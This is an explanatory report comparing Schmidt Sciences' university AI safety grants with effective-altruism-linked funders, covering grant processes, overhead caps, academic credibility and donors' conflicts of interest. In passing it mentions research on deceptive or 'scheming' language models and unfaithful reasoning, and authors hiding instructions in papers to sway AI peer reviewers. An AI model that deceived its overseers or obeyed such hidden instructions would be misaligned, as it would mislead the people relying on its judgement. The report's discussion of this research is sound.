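# Schmidt Sciences' AI safety grants to university labs, compared with funding through effective altruism networks

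## How does AI safety money reach researchers?

Technical AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to catch and contain them when they don't. Some researchers test models for dangerous abilities. Others study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, or look for training methods that make deception less likely. AI companies do a lot of this work in-house. Private donors fund much of the rest because US federal agencies have shown little interest in it, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late-2025 article in Transformer, a publication funded mainly by one of those donors. Governments have become somewhat more involved since then. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds the field, lists a joint program of two US agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, that offers university-led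 projects about $1.5 million each for a year.

Philanthropic money reaches researchers by two main routes. The first is direct university funding, in which a philanthropy chooses the grantee itself and makes a grant to a university for a project led by a named principal investigator (PI). The PI is usually a professor and is responsible for the project's budget and staff. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mostly works this way. The second is EA-linked funding, which comes from donors, funds, fellowships and nonprofits with close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or time. Effective altruists took up the risk of a catastrophe from AI early, which is partly why their community, as Transformer puts it, dominates the field today.

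### A grant's path

When a philanthropy funds university labs, it usually publishes a request for proposals (RFP), which states what research it will pay for and how to apply. Professors submit proposals, the philanthropy picks the winners, and the money goes to the university, which employs the research staff and enrols the students. The philanthropy judges applicants mostly on academic evidence: their research plan, their publication record, and the fact that a university has already vetted and hired them.

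EA-linked funding tends to pass through more organisations on its way to researchers. A donor often gives to an intermediary, which then chooses, trains or hosts the researchers. The researcher may work for a nonprofit, live on a fellowship stipend for ten weeks, or have no employer at all. Because many donors can only give to a charity, an independent researcher often needs one to receive the money for them. In one 2025 grant round, $202,000 for research led by James Payor went to a charity called the Good Forever Foundation. Academic credentials help, but a lot depends on what people already in the field think of the applicant's work.

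### The main EA-linked channels

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest donor. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has some open calls, but its staff usually find grants through their own research. One employee investigates a possible grant, and typically only one other person needs to actively approve it, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In one case, Coefficient approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute 12 days after the first conversation.

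Estimates of Coefficient Giving's AI funding vary widely. Transformer counted more than $205 million since January 2024. Coefficient has since published figures for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that total at least $871 million over the same period: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. The two counts may not cover the same categories, but Transformer's is probably too low, because Manifund points out that Coefficient's public grants database omits some very large grants.

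The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises giving for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a more unusual method. In 2025, twelve part-time evaluators, called Recommenders, ranked the applicants instead of the fund's staff. Each Recommender gave applications a marginal utility function, which estimates how much good the next dollar would do given how much money the applicant would already have. Software can use these functions to work out how a Recommender would spend any sum, by assigning each successive dollar to the application where that person values it most. Tallinn set similar functions for the Recommenders to express how far he wanted to defer to each. The software then simulated many ways of dividing his money among the Recommenders. He could adjust the final amounts, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

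Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and helped build this process, told Manifund founder Austin Chen that its great advantage for donors is that they go last, so they can see which grants another million dollars would fund before deciding whether to give it. The managers still have some power. Manifund reports that some applications evaluators wanted to fund in 2026 did not go through. Between rounds, about 40 people with budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each can approve faster "speculation grants", and getting one guarantees an applicant a place in the next round.

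Manifund tracks other funders and also runs a regranting program, which gives people who work in the field a budget, typically $100,000 or more, and lets each of them make grants alone. Manifund (2025) named regrantors from Google DeepMind and from two nonprofits that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Their published reasons for grants are informal. In Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, the DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda explains a $200,000 grant to the think tank Forethought by saying he had asked it to apply and thinks it does great work. Joel Becker of METR, who gave $150,000 to a young research group in Sydney, wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of it.

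Small grants of this kind can lead to large ones. In August 2023 four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. SFF recommended $276,000 for it in 2025. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that this one success justifies the whole regranting budget to date. But that post was written to raise funds and measures success by money from a later funder, so the case is better evidence of how the funding channels connect than of the research's value.

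Training fellowships choose people before they have much of a track record. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors from AI companies and nonprofits. For its ten-week autumn program, MATS (2026) offered $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing and meals. Depending on the mentor, selection can involve coding tests, work tests, interviews and reference checks. The program accepts technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they reason well, which MATS (2026) describes as a search for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook".

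MATS gets much of its money from EA-linked donors, including SFF, which recommended $289,000 for it in 2025. According to Transformer, applications grew roughly twentyfold in the three years to late 2025. The summer 2026 cohort was the largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and the program has moved to three cohorts a year. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, though it is hard to know how many would have done so anyway.

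The table shows the size of each funder, with Schmidt Sciences included for comparison. Coefficient's figures come from Coefficient itself, and the rest come from Manifund, which combines published totals with estimates. The rows overlap a little because these funders also give through one another.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (AI safety, security and fieldbuilding) | $351m | over $1bn expected |
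| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3m, 88 grants | $63.1m, 115 grants (main round) |
| Schmidt Sciences (AI safety only) | $10m, 27 projects | $20m expected |
| Manifund (all programs) | $6m, 144 grants | $7.05m by 1 November |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m, 20 grants | closed in August |

SFF's totals include some work on subjects other than AI. The EA Forum post *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* put the AI share at about 86%. SFF is also less separate from Coefficient than the table suggests, because Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder in 2026 and is funding $29 million (46%) of the main round.

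### Forum posts as publication and reference

Regrantors and fund managers often first come across a researcher's work online. Many alignment researchers publish on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality, sometimes before or instead of writing a conference paper. They do so mainly because it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the current pace of AI. A LessWrong post is public the same day, and readers' comments provide some of the scrutiny of peer review.

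Researchers can also build a reputation by posting. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have earned existing members' trust, and a professional job in alignment is not enough to get in. The recommended way to earn that trust is to post good alignment work on LessWrong. Organizations use the EA Forum more to publicize programs and funding. MATS advertises its cohorts there, Manifund raises funds there, and grantmakers announce new funds and explain their decisions to readers, who can reply.

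When a researcher applies for a grant or a job, the people deciding may already have been reading that researcher's writing for months. Sometimes the same people run the forum and the funding. Habryka was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund and helped build SFF's process, and in July 2026 he announced a new grant platform, Lightcone Commons. LessWrong's parent organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, is also a grantee, and SFF recommended $1.3 million for it in 2025.

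### A $60,000 grant from 2021

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations from large and small donors, and for years a few part-time managers decided how to spend them. It used to publish unusually frank explanations of its grants. For example, EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) explains a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi for a year of independent research on AI alignment.

Shimi had finished a PhD in the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and had since written several posts on the Alignment Forum. Adam Gleave, the manager who assessed the application, particularly liked a literature review on goal-directedness, the question of what it means for a system to pursue goals. Gleave thought that academia and the AI companies both rewarded this sort of synthesis too little. Shimi also planned to formalise the concept, and Gleave expected the attempt to expose hidden assumptions even if nobody agreed on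 a definition.

Gleave set a fairly high bar for people working alone, since it is hard to be productive in isolation. Shimi met it partly because his PhD had given him research experience, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger was mentoring him for about an hour a week, and he wanted a job at an organisation but was struggling to find one during the pandemic. Hubinger was a guest manager of the fund in that round but took no part in the vote or the final discussion.

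The main doubt was about Shimi's academic record. His earlier papers had only six citations in total, though they had appeared in reasonable conferences, one of them top-tier. Gleave did not know that area of computer science well enough to judge the papers, so he relied mainly on impressions of Shimi's more recent writing about AI. A university hiring committee would probably have relied mainly on the papers.

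That fund no longer takes applications. Its managers announced its closure in August 2026, after more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. They were closing it because other funders had entered the field, the managers had other work to do, and some of their favourite grants had become awkward to make. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) lists grants to individuals, like Shimi's, among those that created legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining money is going to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

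Individuals and new organisations can still apply to the successor fund at any time, and its grants will typically stay below $150,000, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026). The biggest change is in who decides on grants. Lowe Lundin runs the fund full-time, whereas the previous managers mostly had other jobs in the field. It's too early to judge the results because the public database listed none of the fund's grants as of 1 November 2026.

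### How much goes to universities?

EA-linked donors also fund university labs, so the two routes overlap. The May 2021 round included up to $200,000 for David Krueger's new AI safety group at Cambridge. Gleave supported the grant partly because effective altruism had already influenced a large fraction of the people in the field, while academic labs could recruit from the much larger pool of AI researchers with no connection to the movement. The money was unrestricted, and Gleave accepted that Krueger might spend it on a PhD student the fund would not have chosen, reasoning that professors have strong reasons to pick good students.

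Across that whole round, university labs, research centres and graduate students received about $667,000 of the $1.65 million, or 40%. Some of it paid for work on pandemics, and just over half went to individual students rather than labs. The share was far smaller in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, where three university groups, at Oxford, Cornell and Toronto, account for $582,000 of the $34.33 million listed, or 1.7%. Including two projects with ties to Berkeley and Oxford, whose money passes through the nonprofit Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, raises the share to about 4%.

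Coefficient Giving, the most important funder here, does not seem to have published how much of its money goes to universities. It does fund them, but the biggest AI safety grants it has described in 2026 went to independent organisations: $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research and $68 million to Epoch AI. If universities received 2% of the billion dollars it expects to commit this year, they would get as much as Schmidt Sciences is expected to spend on AI safety in total.

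## What does Schmidt Sciences fund, and on what terms?

Eric and Wendy Schmidt set up Schmidt Sciences in 2024 to combine their science philanthropy, which also covers astronomy, biology and climate research. Its AI safety program has had three names since then. In September 2024 the staff drafted a research agenda for SAFE-AI, short for Safety Assurance through Fundamental Science in Emerging AI. Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024) describes a program mainly about finding better ways to test large language models, especially tests that newer models would not quickly make obsolete.

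By February 2025 the program had become AI Safety Science and had chosen its first 27 projects. They shared $10 million, an average of about $370,000 each, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). In 2026 the name changed again, to the Science of Trustworthy AI.

The renaming makes individual awards hard to trace, because universities have announced grants from a 2025 call under the 2026 name. For example, *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026), from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, says that Aylin Caliskan won a 2025 "Science of Trustworthy AI award" of $300,000. Caliskan will study whether language models show motivated reasoning, the human habit of arguing towards a conclusion one already wants. Schmidt's list of awards from its 2025 call includes a project with a very similar title.

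### Why academics?

Schmidt Sciences thinks academics are "underleveraged" in AI safety. Leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models. But Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that companies often have less reason to pay for foundational safety research than to improve their products, especially when the benefits of the research take years to arrive or go to everyone. It therefore treats such research as a public good that philanthropy should pay for.

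That is a good argument for funding people outside companies, but it applies equally to independent nonprofits and universities, and Schmidt Sciences mentions both. The case for funding professors in particular depends on a second claim, that many capable academics would work on safety if they had the money and computing power. The best evidence would be the number of strong proposals the program has to turn down, which the February 2025 announcement did not include.

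### The calls so far

| Call | Award size | Length | Selection | Awards public by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort (announced February 2025) | about $370,000 on average | – | – | 27 projects |
| Inference-time compute (March 2025) | up to $500,000 | 12–18 months | 500-word outline, then full proposals by invitation | 20 projects |
| Science of Trustworthy AI (due May 2026) | up to $1m, or $1m to $5m and more | 1–3 years | staff and external reviewers | none |
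| Interpretability pilot (due May 2026) | $300,000–$1m | 1–3 years | staff and external reviewers | none |
| Multi-agent safety (June 2026) | up to $300,000, or $300,000–$1m | 1–2 years | the partner funders together | none |

The announcement of the first cohort gave neither project lengths nor selection criteria, hence the gaps in the first row.

In *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), Schmidt Sciences called for quick research on what could go wrong with models that use extra computation while answering, usually to reason through a problem in steps. This extra computation is called inference-time compute, and models that use it had become much better in the months before the call. Applicants had seven weeks to name the most critical safety challenge or opportunity the new models had created and explain in up to 500 words how they would tackle it. The staff then invited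 some of them to write full proposals.

The 20 projects from that call could have cost up to $10 million, but probably cost less, since Caliskan's award was well under the maximum. Manifund's 2025 figure for Schmidt exactly matches the first cohort, so it probably leaves out these 20 projects. Schmidt's spending on safety may therefore have been somewhat higher than the usual figure.

The 2026 call allows much bigger projects. Schmidt Sciences divided it into two tiers and said it was most interested in ambitious proposals for the upper one, which starts at $1 million. If all the $20 million expected from Schmidt this year went to that tier, it would pay for 20 projects at $1 million each, or four at $5 million.

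Two narrower calls ran alongside it. The interpretability pilot will fund ways to detect and correct deception by looking inside a model. Schmidt Sciences has said good results could lead to a much larger investment. The multi-agent call covers what happens when many AI agents with different owners interact. Schmidt Sciences runs it with several partners, who together offer up to $10 million, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026).

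Schmidt Sciences was due to decide on the first two of these 2026 calls in summer and on the multi-agent call in autumn. The news list on its front page, *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*, still showed no winners from any of them on 16 November. The decisions may have been made on time, because news of these awards can be slow to appear. The University of Washington announced Caliskan's grant in April 2026, almost a year after the first-stage deadline.

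### Who chooses, and how?

Schmidt's staff and external reviewers judge the proposals for the main 2026 call and the interpretability pilot. They consider how well a proposal fits the research agenda, whether the science is sound, and how much it would reduce risks from advanced AI if it worked. They also consider the team, the budget and whether the plan is realistic. The 2025 call listed novelty and the applicant's track record as criteria. Neither appears by name in the 2026 list, which has "team expertise" instead.

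Schmidt Sciences has also published common reasons proposals fail. Some proposals lack a central question or promise to "explore" a topic without describing any experiments. Others propose a new benchmark without a credible argument that it measures what it is supposed to. Applicants should also be able to explain what the field would learn if the project failed.

For the larger grants, Schmidt prioritizes projects that are a main focus for the lead researcher. This is sensible when funding professors, who often run several grants at once and also teach. Schmidt also prefers teams from more than one lab, though a single lab can apply.

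In the multi-agent call, the argument about commercial incentives became a formal test. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, reviewers ask whether a market failure or something similar makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. Each partner can also add its own conditions to the projects it pays for.

Personal recommendations have a smaller formal role at Schmidt Sciences than in much EA-linked funding. Schmidt Sciences does not accept letters of support, while MATS mentors may check references and Manifund's regrantors can rely on what colleagues tell them. Reviewers may still know the applicants, and the 2026 calls do not name the external reviewers.

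Schmidt Sciences as a whole reviews thousands of proposals a year and may use AI tools to help evaluate them. It accepts proposals only through its open calls, and according to its *FAQs*, each PI may submit up to two new proposals per call in a calendar year.

### Who can apply?

The calls are open to universities, national laboratories, research institutes and other nonprofits anywhere in the world. A company can join a project but not lead it. The recipient must be a US charity or a foreign equivalent, and checking a foreign institution's status can take up to 90 days. Independent researchers can also apply to the multi-agent call, but they need a charity to receive the money for them, as they often do with EA-linked funders.

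No rule reserves the money for professors, but a university fits the requirements well because it has charitable status, an accounts office and staff who can sign for a grant. Applying through a university can also slow an application slightly. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* set an internal deadline for the interpretability pilot a week before Schmidt's own.

Junior faculty can also compete. Stanford University's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award* reports that Syrgkanis, an assistant professor, will work with Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon to study whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

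### What comes with a grant?

Academic labs have much less computing power than AI companies, so Schmidt Sciences offers more than cash. In the first two rounds, researchers could use a computing cluster through the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and got credits to run OpenAI's models. In 2026, applicants to the main call and the interpretability pilot could request either money for computing or time on Schmidt's own machines, and credits were available from several model developers. Schmidt also provides software engineers through its Virtual Institute for Scientific Software, which could help labs that cannot match company salaries. Grantees meet at workshops, and the annual meeting introduces them to other funders and to safety researchers at AI companies.

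Schmidt Sciences usually provides the money as a gift, which needs only a simple letter, while a grant needs a signed contract. Its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents this as a way to reduce paperwork and adjust the terms quickly if circumstances change. The university normally keeps any intellectual property.

The main drawback is that Schmidt pays for multi-year projects one year at a time. The team must report each year on its progress toward the goals in its original proposal, and each further gift depends on that progress, so a three-year award does not guarantee three years of funding. This lets Schmidt stop funding work that is going badly, but it could also discourage a team from dropping its original plan when it finds something more interesting.

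### PhD students and postdocs

A PhD student or postdoc normally gets this money by working on a PI's project. Schmidt lets PIs spend it on students, postdocs and other research staff, and a postdoc can start on the first day of the project. The student needs a supervisor who has won a grant and wants to spend it on them, but doesn't need a public reputation in AI safety or any contact with the funder.

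The awards are modest relative to salaries. An award of $300,000 leaves $270,000 after the maximum 10% for overheads. If a student cost the lab $90,000 a year in stipend, tuition and benefits, that would support one student for three years and nothing else. Some grants also fund several labs. UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes a project shared by professors at Michigan State, Texas and Illinois on removing sensitive information from a model's reasoning. If the grant came from the 2025 call, as its subject suggests, and the three split the largest possible award evenly, each would have had about $150,000 after overheads.

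The length of the grants is a bigger problem. A US PhD often takes five years or more, while the 2025 projects were to last 12 to 18 months and the 2026 ones will last three years at most. A student who starts on one of these grants will probably need other money to finish. As an exception, Schmidt Sciences will pay several years of a postdoc's salary in advance if the law or university rules require it, as in France.

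The alternative is to fund students directly, as the Long-Term Future Fund did in its May 2021 round. Such a grant gives students more freedom to choose a topic their supervisor has no money for. But a fellowship doesn't always cover living costs. Winners of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* will get $7,000 a year for computing and conferences and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but they will still need a university or a PI to pay their stipend and tuition.

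### The 10% cap on indirect costs

Schmidt Sciences generally pays no indirect costs unless it has agreed to them in writing. Its AI safety calls allow indirect costs of up to 10% of the total award, so a university can use up to $50,000 of a $500,000 award for buildings, administration and other overheads.

Universities usually calculate their own overhead rates differently, as a percentage of direct costs (what the project itself spends). At a hypothetical rate of 57%, each $1.57 a university receives pays for $1 of research, so a $500,000 award would leave about $318,000 for the project and $182,000 for overheads. In this example, the cap increases the research money by about 41% at no extra cost to Schmidt.

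But the university still has to run the building. At a 57% overhead rate, a project that spends $450,000 directly would bring in $256,500 for overhead, but only $50,000 under the cap. The university would have to find the other $206,500 elsewhere or spend less on services. That figure probably overstates an AI project's real loss, since software researchers don't need chemistry labs and may do their computing on Schmidt's machines.

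Some universities recover part of the difference from the grant itself. Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs* requires the arts and sciences and engineering faculties to charge foundations at least 15% for indirect costs. On $450,000 of direct costs, that is $67,500, or $17,500 more than Schmidt allows. Harvard can still accept the money if, for example, the PI uses roughly $17,500 of the grant's research budget for salary that the university would otherwise have paid.

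Low caps on indirect costs are common among foundations. The Kavli Foundation, another funder of science, pays indirect costs of up to 15% of direct costs, according to its *Indirect Rate Policy*. The Heinz Endowments pay nothing for general overheads, according to a list kept by Carnegie Mellon University. These limits are well below what many organisations need to stay financially healthy. A study cited in the MacArthur Foundation's *Indirect Cost Policy* found that the financially healthy organisations in its data had indirect cost rates of at least 29%.

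A university loses almost the same amount under Schmidt's cap on indirect costs as under the cap set by the largest EA-linked donor, Coefficient Giving. Its *Policy on Indirect Costs* also limits universities to 10%, but as a share of direct costs, so about $455,000 of a $500,000 grant would go to research.

### AI2050 and pooled funds

Schmidt Sciences also runs AI2050, a separate fellowship program that has backed individual researchers since 2022. *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026) reports that this year's 28 fellows, six senior and 22 early-career, will share up to $16 million over three years. Some work on safety, such as Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon, who studies how to stop robots from behaving unpredictably. Others work on uses of AI such as scientific discovery, so only part of the $16 million is safety funding.

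Some postdocs can win Schmidt money in their own name through AI2050. According to Schmidt Futures, another of the couple's philanthropies, the 2024 early career awards were for postdocs and researchers without tenure and were worth up to $300,000 over two years. *MIT affiliates named 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*, from MIT News, lists a postdoc among the fellows.

Some of Schmidt Sciences' safety money goes through outside funds. Schmidt Sciences is one of the backers of the Alignment Project, an international fund that has made 60 grants so far and was set up by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It also gave to the AI Safety Fund, which is now managed by the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* also lists Jaan Tallinn as a donor. Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing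 Fund as well.

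## Which route gives the field more legitimacy and academic credibility?

A field has legitimacy if people outside it accept that its funders and researchers are entitled to shape research and policy. It has academic credibility if specialists outside the funded group trust its methods and results. A field can have one without the other, since a careful experiment might convince specialists but still look suspect to the public because of who paid for it.

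Direct university funding probably does more for academic credibility, mainly because professors have to convince specialists who are independent of the funder. Its advantage in legitimacy is smaller, since very rich people who have invested in AI companies fund both routes.

### The case for university labs

Professors' careers depend on publishing, usually at conferences whose reviewers have no particular reason to favor AI safety research. The credibility therefore comes mostly from peer review of the funded work, and less from how Schmidt Sciences picks projects.

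A professor's job does not depend on the funder, so a professor who publishes a result that is awkward for the funder might lose the next grant but would keep their salary and could apply elsewhere. Someone on a short fellowship, or at a nonprofit with one main donor, has more to lose. Students and postdocs on a Schmidt grant are less secure than their supervisor, because the grant may be paying for their positions.

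Schmidt Sciences' first cohort also included people who disagree about AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, is among the best-known scientists warning of catastrophic risks. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. Funding both makes it harder to dismiss the program as one camp's project. This helps the program's legitimacy more than its academic credibility. Bengio and Narayanan are two of 27 grantees, and both had strong reputations long before Schmidt funded them.

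University researchers may also benefit from public trust in scientists. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists would act in the public's interest, and argues that AI safety researchers gave up some of this trust by building their own institutions. The survey was about scientists in general, so it doesn't measure trust in a professor whose grant comes from a technology billionaire.

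### How closed is the EA-linked community?

Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in the network it criticises, so it had a reason to be gentle. That makes its criticism a little more believable. Some of its interviewees also know the network well. In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 round, Adam Gleave was a manager and David Krueger was a grantee.

The interviews suggest that knowing people matters a lot. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing people for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they didn't know how to write such papers or were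 too busy.

Some funders also have personal ties to the people they fund. The model-testing nonprofit METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled such conflicts in good faith, but outsiders can't easily check this, which is a problem for legitimacy.

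Other complaints are about the research itself. Specialists in language processing told Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers, often rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. Another group of researchers compared work on "scheming" AI with the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into what the animals did. They worried that most of the papers reporting dangerous AI came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected to find it. These objections are serious, but we can't tell from a handful of interviews and quotations how many outside specialists share them.

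Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community more systematically in an ethnography, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They describe an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they did the work, they examined four mechanisms that sustain it:

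- online community-building, through web forums and career advice
- forecasts of how AI will develop
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

These activities reinforce one another. A student might find the forums through a career adviser, read forecasts there that make the problem seem urgent, and enter a competition or start researching the questions the community considers important. Members later take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring the ideas with them. Donors have sped this up. Ahmed and colleagues point to the FTX Future Fund, which gave the community large sums in 2022 before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

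The ethnography explains well how a group like this sustains itself, but it examines one community in depth and does not compare it with others. Many young fields have their own forums, prizes and career networks, so it is hard to tell from this study whether AI safety is unusually closed.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that 83.1% of collaborations were within either AI safety or AI ethics, rather than between the two. AI ethics researchers concentrate on present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of the selected papers.

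The divide is real but less clean than the headline number implies, because about 51% of the authors in the network had work touching both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two sides, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network. More convincing evidence of the divide is that only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

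Roytburg and Miller had no data on funding. They also left out preprints and forum posts, so they counted only safety researchers who publish at academic conferences. Ethics researchers, who have no comparable connection to effective altruism, collaborated within their own group nearly as often as safety researchers did (68.2% of collaborations, against 73.5%). If peer-reviewed publication doesn't bring the two groups together, paying more professors to do safety research may not either.

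*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined how safety and ethics papers discuss each other. It used an AI model to score more than 3,500 papers and classed 95.4% as disengaged from the other side. This is weak evidence of hostility, because most technical papers have no reason to discuss a neighbouring field. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other side, and ethics papers were more likely to do this than safety papers. Safety papers were more likely to be among the 59 that tried to bridge the divide.

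None of this research isolates the effect of the funding source. The community may have become more closed because of EA-linked donors, because it is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, or because many members believe there is little time left. A fairer test would be to have outside specialists judge the results of similar projects with different funders, without knowing who paid for each.

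### What EA-linked funders can say in reply

EA-linked donors paid for AI safety research when few others would. Krueger says most academics considered alignment "very fringe" until quite recently. If the early donors had waited for academic approval, professors would have a much smaller field to join now.

I think this is a good defence of the donors' past judgement, and it shows that academic opinion can be wrong about what deserves study. But it is a weaker argument for the same arrangement today. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety has become a very popular topic in computer science departments, which have no trouble finding students.

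Researchers also get feedback faster on forums than from conferences. Discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum can be detailed and frank, and it probably improves a lot of research. But commenters there are more likely than conference reviewers to share the author's assumptions, and Krueger has warned that some established academics see LessWrong's users as far more confident than their knowledge justifies. A post can therefore get useful criticism without gaining much credibility elsewhere.

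The best reply is that peer review in machine learning is under strain. Reviewing is difficult and unpaid, and some academics now have ChatGPT do it for them. ICML, one of the main conferences, has condemned this and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from an AI. Gleave told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts.

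This narrows the gap between the two routes, though even a rushed reviewer is more likely than a commenter on a specialist forum to be an outsider. Some researchers with EA-linked funding also submit to the same conferences. Academic credibility depends at least partly on how researchers publish, which a funder on either route could influence.

### Trust through rules of evidence

A funder could also ask for good evidence directly, wherever the researcher works. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a code of eight principles for this. Researchers would register their plans in advance, report failed results, and disclose their funding and conflicts of interest. At least one independent team would have to try to disprove any major safety claim.

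The requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher. Someone exploring an early idea would only need to label guesses as guesses, keep a list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, but would normally have to meet all eight principles if a company might use their claim to justify releasing a model. The same requirements would apply whether the claim appeared in a LessWrong post or a conference paper.

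Navaie's evidence that the field needs more independent checks is suggestive but limited. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%.

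A separate audit of eight influential papers, mostly from AI companies, gave all four groups zero for full reporting and disclosure. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero in every group, but the accompanying table gives three of them scores between 0.75 and 1 out of 2.

Navaie suggests that funders spend 5–10% of their safety budgets on teams trying to refute prominent results. At this year's expected spending, that would be $1 million to $2 million for Schmidt Sciences and at least $50 million for Coefficient Giving. Nobody has yet tested whether the code makes research more reliable. If it does, it should help academic credibility more than legitimacy, because testing a result doesn't settle who should have chosen the question.

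### How independent is Schmidt?

Schmidt Sciences is less closely tied to effective altruism than Coefficient Giving is, but Eric Schmidt has a large financial interest in AI. He owns about 1% of Anthropic, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg story republished by The Straits Times (*Former Google chief Eric Schmidt’s 1% Anthropic stake*, 2026). At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that stake would be worth nearly $10 billion, almost 500 times what his philanthropy expects to spend on AI safety this year. Schmidt and Anthropic declined to comment, and it is unclear whether he has sold any of the stake. He has also invested in other AI companies, including Mistral AI and Reflection AI.

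Schmidt Sciences has a conflict of interest because it pays researchers to find ways of testing large language models, and bad results could hurt a company in which its founder has billions of dollars. There is no public evidence that Schmidt has used a grant to protect an investment. But people deciding whether to trust a funder often have to judge its incentives because they can't see its private decisions.

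Personal connections also affect legitimacy. *Eric Schmidt's path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Schmidt met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, through Cami Clark, a former partner of Schmidt's who later married Amodei. Schmidt then put tens of millions of dollars into the company's $124 million funding round in 2021. The main EA-linked donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have the same kind of conflict of interest. Anthropic's announcement of that round named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant.

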